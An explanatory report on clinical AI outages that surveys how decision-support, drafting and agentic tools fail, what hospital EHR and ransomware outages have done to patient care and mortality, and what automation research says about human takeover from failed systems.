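# How clinicians take over from clinical AI during outages, and keep their patient data and decision support

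## What clinical AI does, and the ways it can become unavailable

Clinical AI is software, usually built on machine learning, that hospitals use in patient care and the paperwork around it. Some of it monitors vital signs and raises an alert when a patient seems to be getting worse, and some drafts doctors' notes. A newer kind phones patients, sorts their answers and decides who needs to see a clinician. By January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), an article from Stanford's Department of Medicine.

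Nearly all of this software depends on other systems, especially the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main system for patient notes, orders, results and medicines. An outage is any period in which a system is unavailable, or too slow or faulty to use safely, whatever the cause. During a clinical AI outage, somebody has to do the software's work. How hard that is depends mostly on what the work was and which other systems failed at the same time.

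### Advising, drafting and acting

Reviews of clinical AI tend to sort it by technology. *From assistance to autonomy* (Chen, Qin and Chen, 2026), a review of AI in heart medicine, distinguishes three kinds. Predictive AI forecasts an outcome from existing data, generative AI produces new text or images, and agentic AI pursues a goal through several steps, using other software along the way. For outages, it is more useful to sort the software by whether it advises, drafts or acts. These categories roughly match the first three, though a generative system can advise as well as draft.

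Decision support software gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, dose checks or recommendations about a particular patient. The Christ Hospital in Cincinnati has tested a generative assistant for heart failure patients who recently left hospital. The assistant proposes a diagnosis and a treatment, and the cardiologist on call approves them, according to the press release *Clinical Trial Using AI Scores High Marks for Patients with Heart Failure* (The Christ Hospital Health Network, 2026). If the assistant stops working, the cardiologist goes back to reading the patient's record and working out the treatment alone, which is slower, but the cardiologist makes the final decision either way.

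Failures are harder to notice in AI that sends alerts, because clinicians don't request them and a screen without alerts looks the same whether the patients are stable or the model is off. Handler describes a 2025 hospital study in which a model using continuous vital signs from wearable sensors predicted deterioration up to 8 to 24 hours before the standard hospital alerts. If such a model fails, the standard alerts still work and nurses can check patients more often, but clinicians lose the extra hours of warning.

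Drafting software prepares text that a clinician then checks. Duke Health in North Carolina built a tool called Scout that summarizes a patient's whole record, including notes going back years, in one to three minutes and links every claim to its source. Duke opened it to all its trained physicians and advanced practice providers in early July 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Duke Health's answer to EHR information overload*. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, according to the deployment study *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026). If it stops partway through a summary, no treatment is interrupted, but the clinician has to read the chart. Duke's chief digital officer told Becker's Hospital Review that clinicians in a randomized trial, not yet peer reviewed, finished tasks roughly 40% faster with Scout.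 Losing it would then add about 40% to the time per task if "faster" means more tasks per hour, or about 67% if it means less time per task.

The same is not true of a clinical AI agent, which carries out steps of care or administration itself, such as messaging patients or preparing orders. Dora, a voice system from the UK company Ufonia, phones people after cataract surgery. It had completed over 60,000 appointments for the National Health Service by July 2025, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations*. Dora asks about redness, pain, vision problems, new floaters and flashing lights, according to Newcastle University. If Dora stops working, a nurse has to make the calls, ask about those symptoms and decide who needs an examination.

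Figures in BBC's *AI assistant eases NHS pressure in cataract care* allow a rough estimate of that work. Frimley Health, an NHS trust, does about 5,000 cataract procedures a year, and a Dora call lasts about eight minutes. With one follow-up call per procedure, a week without Dora would leave staff with about 96 calls, which would take about 13 hours. A hospital can probably find that time, provided somebody knows which patients have not been called. The consequences of a missed call also vary. In the Moorfields trial, which tests Dora in languages other than English, all 800 patients also attend their usual appointment in person. In routine use, about two-thirds of Dora's patients needed no such appointment, so the call may have been the only check for many of them.

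Staff have less room to absorb an outage on a live phone line. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the institute is expanding a voice agent to all eight of its locations, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. If an outage reversed that cut and the number of callers stayed the same, the nurses' direct calls would nearly triple at once.

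One product can belong to more than one category. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, and the companies that sell them are now adding functions for placing prescriptions and test orders, according to The Infinite Loop, published by the AI cloud company Nebius. A hospital therefore has to classify each function separately, because a scan order may be needed sooner than a note, which can wait until the evening.

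Agents are also the least studied of the three. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, found that early deployments were concentrated in administrative work and that most of the agents they cataloged had no peer-reviewed evaluation. None had been tested in a prospective study of its effect on care.

### The chain behind one request

Suppose a doctor on a ward asks a record-search tool whether her patient has ever reacted badly to a contrast dye. Her workstation sends the question over the hospital network, and a login service confirms who she is and which records she may open. Duke, for instance, limits its tool, Scout, to clinicians who already have a treatment relationship with the patient. Scout opens from a tab inside Epic, Duke's EHR, so clinicians can use it only while Epic is running.

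The tool then needs the patient's data, which it gets through an interface, software that passes data between the EHR and other programs. Duke builds its additions to Epic with SMART on FHIR, a standard for such interfaces. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to the EHR database at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. They used another standard, the Model Context Protocol, which lets a model call outside tools to fetch what it needs.

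Many AI applications run on a cloud host, a company that rents out computers and storage. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARE-link)* (2026) describes a diabetes management system in which patients write on WhatsApp. A chatbot service on Microsoft's Azure cloud receives the message, and the software adds patient data from a database, also on Azure, before a language model handles it. The answer returns by the same route. The model often belongs to another company, the model provider.

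| Link | What clinicians lose when it breaks |
|---|---|
| Device | One workstation or phone; another one will usually do |
| Hospital network | Every shared system in the affected area, even if the servers are running |
| Identity login | Entry to systems that still work; people already logged in may be able to carry on for a while |
| EHR | The patient record, ordering, and any AI tool that opens inside the EHR |
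| Interface | The flow of patient data to the AI; the EHR itself looks normal |
| Cloud host | The AI application, and any task lists or logs it keeps there |
| Model provider | The AI's answers; the tool may open as usual and then return errors, as may other products that use the same model |

The links in the chain vary by system. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't depend on an outside model provider, while a patient-facing system such as CARE-link also depends on the patient's phone and a messaging company. A request needs every link to work, so each added link makes failure more likely. For illustration, if each of seven links works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 99.3% of the time (0.999 to the seventh power). One link would be down for about 9 hours a year, and the chain for about 61. Real failures are often not independent,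 because a network fault can take out several links together.

### Five outage situations

Hospitals planned for EHR failures well before they had AI agents. *Contingency Planning* (2014), one of the US government's SAFER guides (Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience), defines EHR unavailability as when users "cannot access all or part of the EHR", and treats occasional episodes as inevitable. According to the government's page for the current edition, *SAFER Guides* (2025), there is still a contingency guide for planned and unplanned EHR unavailability, and a separate guide on organizational responsibilities now covers AI-enabled systems. The 2014 definition does not cover an agent that runs on an outside host and fails while the EHR works normally. For clinicians, there are five situations to plan for.

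In an AI-only outage, the AI stops and everything else keeps working. Clinicians can still read the whole patient record and place orders. They lose the work the AI was doing and, if it was an agent, possibly the only record of which tasks it had started. Staff may also have no written procedure to follow, since the EHR is up and nobody has declared an emergency.

The AI can also keep running with missing or old data. This happens when the interface breaks or falls behind, but it can also happen when every connection is working. Masayoshi and colleagues warned that long, repetitive record data might exceed the amount of text their model could take in at once. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARE-link)* describes an EHR and a chatbot that run as separate services, so one can fail without the other. The AI's designers decide whether it then refuses to answer or answers from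 the data it has. An answer that leaves out this morning's potassium result may read as fluently as a complete one.

An EHR outage takes away much more. Texas Medical Association's *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime* lists appointment schedules, lab results and medical records among the losses. AI tools that open inside the EHR also become unavailable. Some hospitals keep a read-only backup, a separate, regularly updated copy of patient records that clinicians can view and print. An AI agent hosted separately from the EHR may keep running. For example, it may phone patients from a list it received that morning but be unable to file their answers in the EHR.

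In a total outage the EHR, the AI and the network all fail, and sometimes the phones too. Staff work from paper, memory and whatever they printed beforehand.

The remaining situation is degraded service, in which the system is running but is slow or wrong. Xu and colleagues cite a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case. The model was still running, but the patients had changed since it was trained. Some of the extra alerts may well have been right, but a nurse could not have told which from the screen. Degraded service also makes mode confusion more likely, which is a user's mistaken belief about what state an automated system is in or what it is doing.

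A hospital or supplier can bring about any of these on purpose, most often an AI-only outage. Nebraska Medicine shelved an AI tool for its cancer registry after its accuracy peaked near 80% in a pilot (Bruce 2026, *The pilot we killed*). Suppliers can also retire a model or switch it off over a safety concern. A planned withdrawal gives staff a date to prepare for, but it may be permanent, so they need a substitute they can keep up for months. An emergency withdrawal may come with as little notice as a crash.

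### Takeover on a ward

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical study from the AI Now Institute, opens with a fictional night nurse who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift. She is a composite based on real nurses' experiences. A nurse in her position on a surgical ward might work with an agent that has three open tasks for the patient in bed 12. It has asked the pharmacist about a blood thinner dose, it is due to request a potassium test for 4:00, and it has drafted a message to the patient's daughter about going home.

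The agent stops at 2:10, so it can't act on the pharmacist's reply at 2:15. At 2:50 the nurse notices that the dose is still blank, phones the pharmacist and writes down the answer. This is a takeover, which means that a clinician takes control of work an AI system was doing. The takeover time, measured from the automation's failure to the first correct human action, is 40 minutes. The message to the daughter stays unsent because the hospital chose that as its safe state, the predefined condition a function enters when it fails and nobody has yet taken over.

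The nurse learns about the potassium test from the handoff record, a continuously updated list of the agent's open tasks, which the hospital stores where clinicians can read it if the agent stops. She calls the doctor on duty and explains what is due and why, and the doctor agrees to take care of it. That exchange is a handoff, the transfer of information about the work and responsibility for it. It is complete only when the receiving clinician has accepted it, so a note on the doctor's desk would not have been enough. At 3:30 the EHR fails as well, and the ward switches to its downtime procedures, the backup methods, often on paper, that staff use during an outage. The doctor fills in a paper lab form, and the laboratory phones back with the result.

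An AI agent that fails may stop halfway through a series of steps, with a referral sent but the appointment not booked. A nurse knows when her shift ends, so she can finish her work or leave it at a suitable point, and tell the next nurse what worries her. If something is unclear later, the ward can phone her to ask why she held back a dose. Nobody can question a failed agent, so staff have only what it had already saved somewhere else, which may be very little. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* reports that Scout, as Duke deployed it, kept no memory from one task to the next. Restarting the agent does not fully solve this, because a language model that explains an earlier action is composing a new text from whatever logs survive.

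Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected to remain responsible for monitoring tasks they had passed to AI, and for the consequences. But agents act without prompting, as *Agentic AI in Dermatology* points out, so often no clinician is waiting for a result and would notice if it didn't arrive. An oncologist interviewed by Targeted Oncology (2026) described an AI-assisted program that contacts cancer patients three times a week and passes problems to a nurse or an advanced practice provider. If the program stopped contacting patients, the nurse would receive no problems, just as in a week when every patient felt well.

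## What hospital outages have done to patients and care

Researchers have measured what happens when hospitals lose patient records, laboratory systems and networks, but they have not yet done this for AI agents. Evidence about AI outages therefore has to come from these older kinds of failure. The outages researchers studied lasted from a few hours to four weeks, and their causes included a faulty update, an overloaded server and ransomware.

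Outages can harm patients in several ways. Clinicians may lack information, such as an allergy or an earlier test result, and tests and treatment may take longer. Ambulances may take patients to a hospital farther away. Staff may make mistakes with paper forms and other procedures they rarely use. Most studies cover only one or two of these problems, and those that count deaths usually can't show which problem caused them.

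### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, and the Windows computers that installed it crashed. Technicians had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on US hospitals remotely, using a system they already had for detecting ransomware attacks. The system sent signals to hospitals' public internet addresses every three hours and recorded which ones responded. Every two and a half hours, it also tested the endpoints through which Epic's EHR shares data with other software.

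Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption. The EHR data endpoints of 52 healthcare organizations, which together ran 299 hospitals, stopped responding. Their median downtime was 5.1 hours, and the middle half were down for 2.5 to 8.1 hours. The system recorded 128 endpoint failures on July 19, compared with about 6 on an ordinary day in the two weeks before. About 8% of hospital services were out for more than 48 hours.

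Tully and colleagues tried to identify the purpose of each of the 1,098 affected services. They judged that 239 (22%) were directly related to patient care, including staff portals for reading records, systems for viewing scans, and fetal monitoring systems. Another 631 either had no clinical role, such as donation pages, or could not be identified. Therefore, not all of the 759 hospitals lost clinical systems.

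Scanning from outside also can't confirm whether clinicians were able to use their EHR. The EHR may have still worked on the wards when a hospital's endpoint stopped responding, or clinicians may have been locked out while the endpoint responded normally. The median of 5.1 hours is rough because the tests were two and a half hours apart. Most of the hospitals in the sample use Epic, and the method has trouble detecting cloud services, where many AI applications run.

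### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization out of its systems until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on deaths. It links a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. In an earlier working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

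Comparing patients who were in the hospital when the attack began with patients who had gone home shortly before would overstate the attack's harm. People with long stays are more likely to be in the hospital on any given day, and they tend to be sicker, so some of them would have died without an attack.

The economists accounted for this by making the same comparison at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. They excluded hospitals in the attacked hospital's region because those might have been taking its patients. At the comparison hospitals, the death rate was about 2.8 percentage points higher among patients still in the hospital on the date of the attack than among those already discharged. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was about 4.0 points. The difference, about 1.2 points, is the estimated effect of the attack.

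In their appendix, Neprash and colleagues estimate that in-hospital mortality rose by 1.27 percentage points (standard error 0.44), after adjustment for age, illness and type of admission. Average in-hospital mortality in the sample was 3.74%, so this is a relative increase of about 34%. When they used hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group, the estimate was 1.40 points (standard error 0.45), or about 38%. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first estimate and from 0.5 to 2.3 for the second. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the increase, but the relative increase could be anywhere from about a tenth to three-fifths.

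*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), puts the resulting toll at 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the study period, or about one a month. The figures come from Neprash and colleagues, whose data cover only patients with traditional Medicare.

The estimates warrant caution because removing the two largest attacks lowered them slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, and the 1.15-point estimate was no longer significant at the 5% level. The working paper's main estimate was also lower, at only 0.77 points (P = 0.07). But that paper found a larger increase, of 1.3 to 1.9 points, in the 31 attacks where news coverage described diverted ambulances or delayed care, as would be expected if disruption was causing the deaths.

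McGlave and colleagues also found no similar increase in 30-day mortality. Any deaths the attacks caused should appear in that figure too, although the many other deaths over a month could have hidden them. Slow discharges may also have kept some dying patients in the hospital who would otherwise have died at home or in a hospice. The published estimate is good evidence that more patients died in attacked hospitals, but weaker evidence of how many deaths the attacks caused.

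Claims data don't show why a patient died, but they contain some clues. In the first week of an attack, outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%, while the number of clinicians providing services did not change compared with other hospitals. This suggests that staff were still working but without some of the tools they needed.

A short attack may do much less harm. WannaCry, which spread through England's National Health Service (NHS) in May 2017, lasted less than 24 hours. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found about 6% fewer admissions per day at infected hospitals, but no significant change in total activity across the NHS and no difference in mortality. A later paper, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, linked WannaCry's impact to a higher hospital mortality index in 2017.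 But that index covers a whole year, so it is a poor way to detect the effect of one week's disruption, and the affected hospitals may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Patients who went elsewhere

In the first week of a ransomware attack, patient numbers at the attacked hospital fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the department, and ambulance arrivals fell by 26%, according to McGlave and colleagues. Numbers recovered within two to three weeks. Emergency visits fell and recovered more slowly in California, according to Abouk and Powell's *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024). Visits at the targeted hospitals were down by 8% in the first week and 16% in the second, and took up to eight weeks to recover, as Physician's Weekly reported in *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* (2024). At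 nearby hospitals, emergency visits were up by 7% in the third week.

An outage at one health system can affect neighboring hospitals. On May 1, 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego County health system whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of the county's acute inpatient discharges. The system lost its EHR and imaging systems, and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) followed two emergency departments at a neighboring health system whose computers were working normally.

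| Two neighboring emergency departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Median stay of patients admitted to the hospital | 614 min | 822 min | 680 min |
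| Suspected stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Median time from arrival to CT scan for stroke | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

A 15% increase in daily visits more than doubled the number of people who gave up and left. Hospitals across the county normally diverted ambulances for a combined 27 hours a day, and this rose to 47 hours during the attack. The two departments still scanned patients for stroke as quickly as before, even though they confirmed 47 strokes instead of 22, presumably because they gave those patients priority and others waited longer.

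This is a before-and-after comparison in one county, with no comparison group of unaffected hospitals. An outbreak of illness or a seasonal change could explain part of the increase, but its timing fits the attack, and the California figures from Abouk and Powell show a change in the same direction.

Evidence on deaths at hospitals near an attacked one is mixed. Neprash and colleagues estimated that the death rate at hospitals in the same region changed by 0.13 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.15, which is consistent with no effect. Straw and colleagues cite a study by Pham and colleagues in which the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside a hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals next to an attacked one. Those percentages must come from few patients (one in 22 would be 4.5%), so the size of the drop means little. Both findings can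 be true, because an average over all inpatients could easily hide harm to the few for whom a delay of minutes matters.

Diverting patients is more dangerous when the next hospital is farther away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* reports that admissions fell by similar amounts in the first week, 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones. But Straw and colleagues note that the nearest hospital still working was four to seven times farther away for the rural patients.

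### Slower tests and treatment

In November 2017 a Swedish county of 457,000 people planned to shut down its EHR for 44 hours to install an update. The servers were too small for the new version, and the downtime grew to 96 hours. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms happened to be collecting workload ratings from emergency staff at the time, and reported them in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (2019). The county's three emergency departments saw about as many patients per hour as usual, but they had different backups.

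| Hospital | Backup for tracking patients | Additional staff | Median stay, normal and outage | Patients per bed, normal and outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping (university) | Shared digital list, with a whiteboard in reserve | A doctor, a nurse and an enrolled nurse | 3 h 56 min, 4 h 15 min | 0.42, 0.48 |
| Norrköping (urban) | None | One junior doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min, 4 h 50 min | 0.71, 1.59 |
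| Motala (rural) | Central whiteboard | One doctor for triage in the daytime | 2 h 47 min, 2 h 51 min | 0.45, 0.47 |

Norrköping, which had no substitute for the EHR's patient list, did far worse than the other two hospitals. Wretborn and colleagues suspect that the missing list was part of the reason, but a comparison of three hospitals of different sizes can't prove it. Motala's department is small enough for staff to see most of it at a glance, which may also have helped.

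The share of staff ratings that indicated high workload rose from 23% to 41% at Motala, even though waiting times there gave no sign of difficulty. The rise was smaller at Linköping, from 29% to 38%, and Norrköping was too busy to collect any ratings. Staff may be able to prevent delays for patients for four days by working harder, but it is doubtful that they could do so for a month. The Swedish departments also had over a month's notice of the planned part of the shutdown, so they were better prepared for the breakdown than they would have been for a sudden failure.

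Laboratories are a common source of delay. Ratwani, a healthcare human factors researcher, reports in slides for the US National Academies that downtime delays each laboratory test by an average of 20 minutes, with a range of 8 to 36. That is a nuisance for most patients but could be serious for someone with a suspected heart attack. The backlog grows in a longer failure. When an English hospital lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks in 2016, patients in its ambulatory care unit waited six to eight hours for blood results, instead of the normal maximum of about two.

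Surgery slows down as well, though less. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which patients exposed to EHR downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room (confidence interval 8% to 12%), or about 18 minutes on a three-hour operation, and 4% longer in the hospital afterward (1% to 8%). Outages can disrupt cancer treatment much more because it depends on machines and stored plans. At one cancer service in the review by Straw and colleagues, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy initially dropped by 63%.

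### Decisions without the usual information

The best account of how clinicians make decisions when information is missing also comes from the English pathology failure. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* (Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 doctors, nurses, other staff and board members, held two to five months after the failure. Their hospital used a neighboring hospital's laboratory, which normally processed about 2,000 samples a day for them. When the laboratory's computer system failed, staff went back to paper and asked wards to send only urgent requests.

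Consultants, the most senior doctors, were mostly untroubled by the failure. Some said they had trained before doctors ordered large batches of tests, and that the failure made people use their clinical judgment. Junior doctors found it much harder. One explained that a patient's kidney results may be abnormal but unchanged for years. Without the earlier results, doctors couldn't tell whether an abnormal result was new, so they gave intravenous fluids to be safe, and some patients probably didn't need them. The consultants may have been right that many routine tests are unnecessary, but unlike the juniors, they had the authority to decide that a test could wait.

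The hospital reviewed its incident reports and concluded that the failure had harmed nobody. This is limited reassurance, because unnecessary fluids or a late antibiotic might never lead to an incident report. A consultant pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment because the computer normally checked that samples were in order and, in the rush, nobody had done so by hand. The patient came to no harm, which the pathologist put down to luck.

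In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for hospitals in London, had a much worse outcome than the 2016 failure of a similar service. Straw and colleagues cite news reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from canceled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death. This does not reliably show that the Synnovis failure was more dangerous, because the two differed in size and cause, and the attention Synnovis attracted probably led to a more thorough search for harm. Surgeons at the 2016 hospital had also canceled planned operations that needed blood, accepting the lesser harm of cancellation to avoid a more serious one.

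Straw and colleagues collected many other examples from 59 studies and from posts on the discussion site Reddit. In one hospital, if staff missed an allergy on admission, the ward was unlikely to discover it later. Radiographers could not check whether patients were allergic to contrast dye. Some cancer doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Of the 316 harms the review lists, 184 come from Reddit. A clinician on the team read each post for relevance, but nobody could confirm the events against patient records. The list is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often.

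### Procedures that fail when staff need them

Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 patient safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an event during EHR downtime. Of these, 48.7% concerned laboratory orders and results, and 14.5% concerned medication, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down*. Identifying patients correctly was a common problem. In 46% of the reports, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or had none to follow. Only 27.6% indicated that the procedures had worked.

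People file reports when something goes wrong, so these percentages leave out outages in which the paper forms worked perfectly, and they don't describe downtime in general. The figure of 76 in 80,381 also doesn't show that downtime is rarely harmful, because nobody knows how many hours of downtime the reports cover. The reporting system may also be offline during an outage. In posts that Straw and colleagues read, some hospital workers said they had been discouraged from reporting problems during a cyberattack and feared losing their jobs.

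Still, the reports fit what happened elsewhere. The English hospital had no agreed crisis plan when its pathology system failed, and it underestimated how long the failure would last. Its surgeons soon received a flow chart showing which operations could go ahead, and they saw little risk to safety. Doctors on the medical wards, who relied more on improvised methods, were more worried. Clinicians in San Diego recalled that the first two weeks, before hospitals had developed workarounds, were the worst. If that is typical, much of the harm in a long outage comes early, while staff are still inventing procedures that the hospital could have written beforehand.

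### What carries over to an AI outage

None of these figures applies directly to an AI-only outage. The 34% to 38% increase in mortality comes from hospitals under criminal attack, many of which lost several major systems together. When only the AI stops, the patient record is still available and the hospital will rarely need to turn ambulances away, so the direct harm should usually be smaller. An AI agent that handles urgent calls could be an exception, because a caller with a serious symptom might wait in a queue that nobody is watching.

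The closest parallel to an AI agent outage is the loss of the patient list in Norrköping. The emergency department no longer had an overview of who was there, how urgent each case was and what was supposed to happen next, though it still had its doctors, beds and paper forms. An agent's task list contains the same kind of information about the patients it handles, so a hospital without a handoff record could have similar trouble if the agent went down.

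In the pathologist's story, the laboratory computer had been checking samples in the background. When it failed, staff took over the task they could see and missed the check. Similarly, an agent that messages patients may also be confirming phone numbers or looking for duplicate appointments. A nurse who takes over the messages won't know to do those things unless somebody has written them down.

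Hospitals have had decades to prepare for EHR downtime, but procedures were still missing or ignored in nearly half of the reports that Larsen and colleagues found. Hospitals seem unlikely to do better with agent outages, since agents are much newer. The risk grows if the EHR and the agents fail at the same time. A hospital that has handed its follow-up calls to an agent may have reassigned the nurses who used to make them, and in a ransomware attack it would also need those nurses on the wards.

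Harm from an AI-only outage would also be harder to measure. Outside scans can miss cloud-hosted services, and insurance claims record only the care that patients received. If nobody makes a follow-up call, there may be no claim or incident report to show it.

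## How well people take over from automation

A clinician who takes over from failed software has to notice that it has stopped, understand where the work stands, and then act. The nurse looking after bed 12 made the right phone call 40 minutes after the agent failed. Nearly all of that time passed before she noticed the blank dose, and she knew what to do once she saw it.

Her takeover was easy because the task was familiar and the gap was obvious. Psychologists and engineers have studied harder takeovers since the 1970s, mostly in power plants, cockpits and cars. Few studies have looked at takeovers in hospitals, apart from some recent work on whether doctors lose skills when they use AI.

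### Why watching a machine is poor preparation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that only someone who has been running the process all along can do this well.

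People watching an automated system become worse at noticing problems, the first step in taking over, because their attention fades. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Keeping a written log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. She concluded that an alarm has to detect the problems, and then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

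A person who only watches a process doesn't build up an understanding of it. An experienced operator remembers the latest readings and has already worked out what they mean, what will probably happen next and what she intends to do about it. That takes time, and Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once can act only on minimal information.

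The third step depends on skill, which fades without practice. An expert operator who has spent years monitoring the machine may have become a beginner again. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than an ordinary day.

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over when automation fails the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In one laboratory test, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make recommendations. When the program failed, they took longer to make decisions. This delay was associated with poor situation awareness, meaning a poor understanding of what was happening and what was likely to happen next. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. The experimenters thought the most likely cause was that participants had switched from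 working things out to passively receiving answers.

A nurse is usually with another patient rather than watching an agent the way a plant operator watches a panel, so vigilance experiments probably underestimate how long a silent failure could last on a ward.

### Whether more automation makes failure worse

If being out of the loop is the problem, people should do worse after a failure when the machine had been doing more of the work. To test this, researchers often use four stages to describe how much a machine does. In a hospital, first-stage software draws attention to an abnormal reading. At the second stage, it combines several readings into a diagnosis; at the third, it recommends a treatment; and at the fourth, it carries out the treatment, as an automated infusion pump does. The degree of automation is higher when a system covers later stages or does more within one of them.

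The lumberjack effect is the idea that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. For each study, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and calculated how closely performance followed the ranking, as a correlation from −1 (performance always falls as automation increases) to +1 (it always rises).

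While the automation worked, the average correlation was +0.51 across 16 studies. When it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34 across nine studies. Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29 across 11 studies). These correlations measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much, so they can't be converted into minutes or errors.

The effect looked much stronger in six studies that compared software that only gathers or analyzes information with software that also chooses an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six studies seem to have measured that performance, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, so the estimate is much less reliable than it looks. If it holds, the main increase in risk for a hospital would come somewhere between a tool that summarizes a chart and one that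 recommends or gives a treatment.

The experiments didn't all agree. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. According to the meta-analysis, situation awareness in that experiment rose with the degree of automation, and performance after failure hardly changed. In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students.

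Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operating crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

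In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation in this experiment never failed. It was a computer system that helped crews follow procedures, and the fault was in a plant valve that didn't close. A working system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The awareness measure also tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. Each condition had only eight crews, too few to rule out a real difference. The crews did rate themselves as more out of the loop with more automation.

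Because of the first objection, hospitals planning for outages can learn little from Jamieson and Skraaning's result. The result is encouraging for cases where a patient gets worse while the AI is still working, which the experiment resembles. In an outage, the AI stops working while the patient's condition stays the same. The meta-analysis does cover breakdowns, but mostly with students doing simple tasks they had just learned.

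That weakness matters because trained crews have procedures and colleagues that students in a laboratory don't. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments can't reliably predict how people will perform in them. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. A hospital would still be wise to assume that staff will find it harder to take over from an agent than from an alert. If that assumption is wrong, the hospital will have spent some money on unnecessary preparation. If it wrongly assumes otherwise, patients could be left without care.

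### Takeover times in cars

Driving researchers have measured takeovers more often than anyone else. Some automated cars drive themselves and signal the driver to take control when they are approaching a situation they can't handle. The time budget is the time between that signal and the moment the automation reaches its limit.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied non-urgent requests for drivers to resume control. They tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without a distracting task, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and their times were slower and more varied when they were busy with another task. The researchers advised designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average, according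 to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

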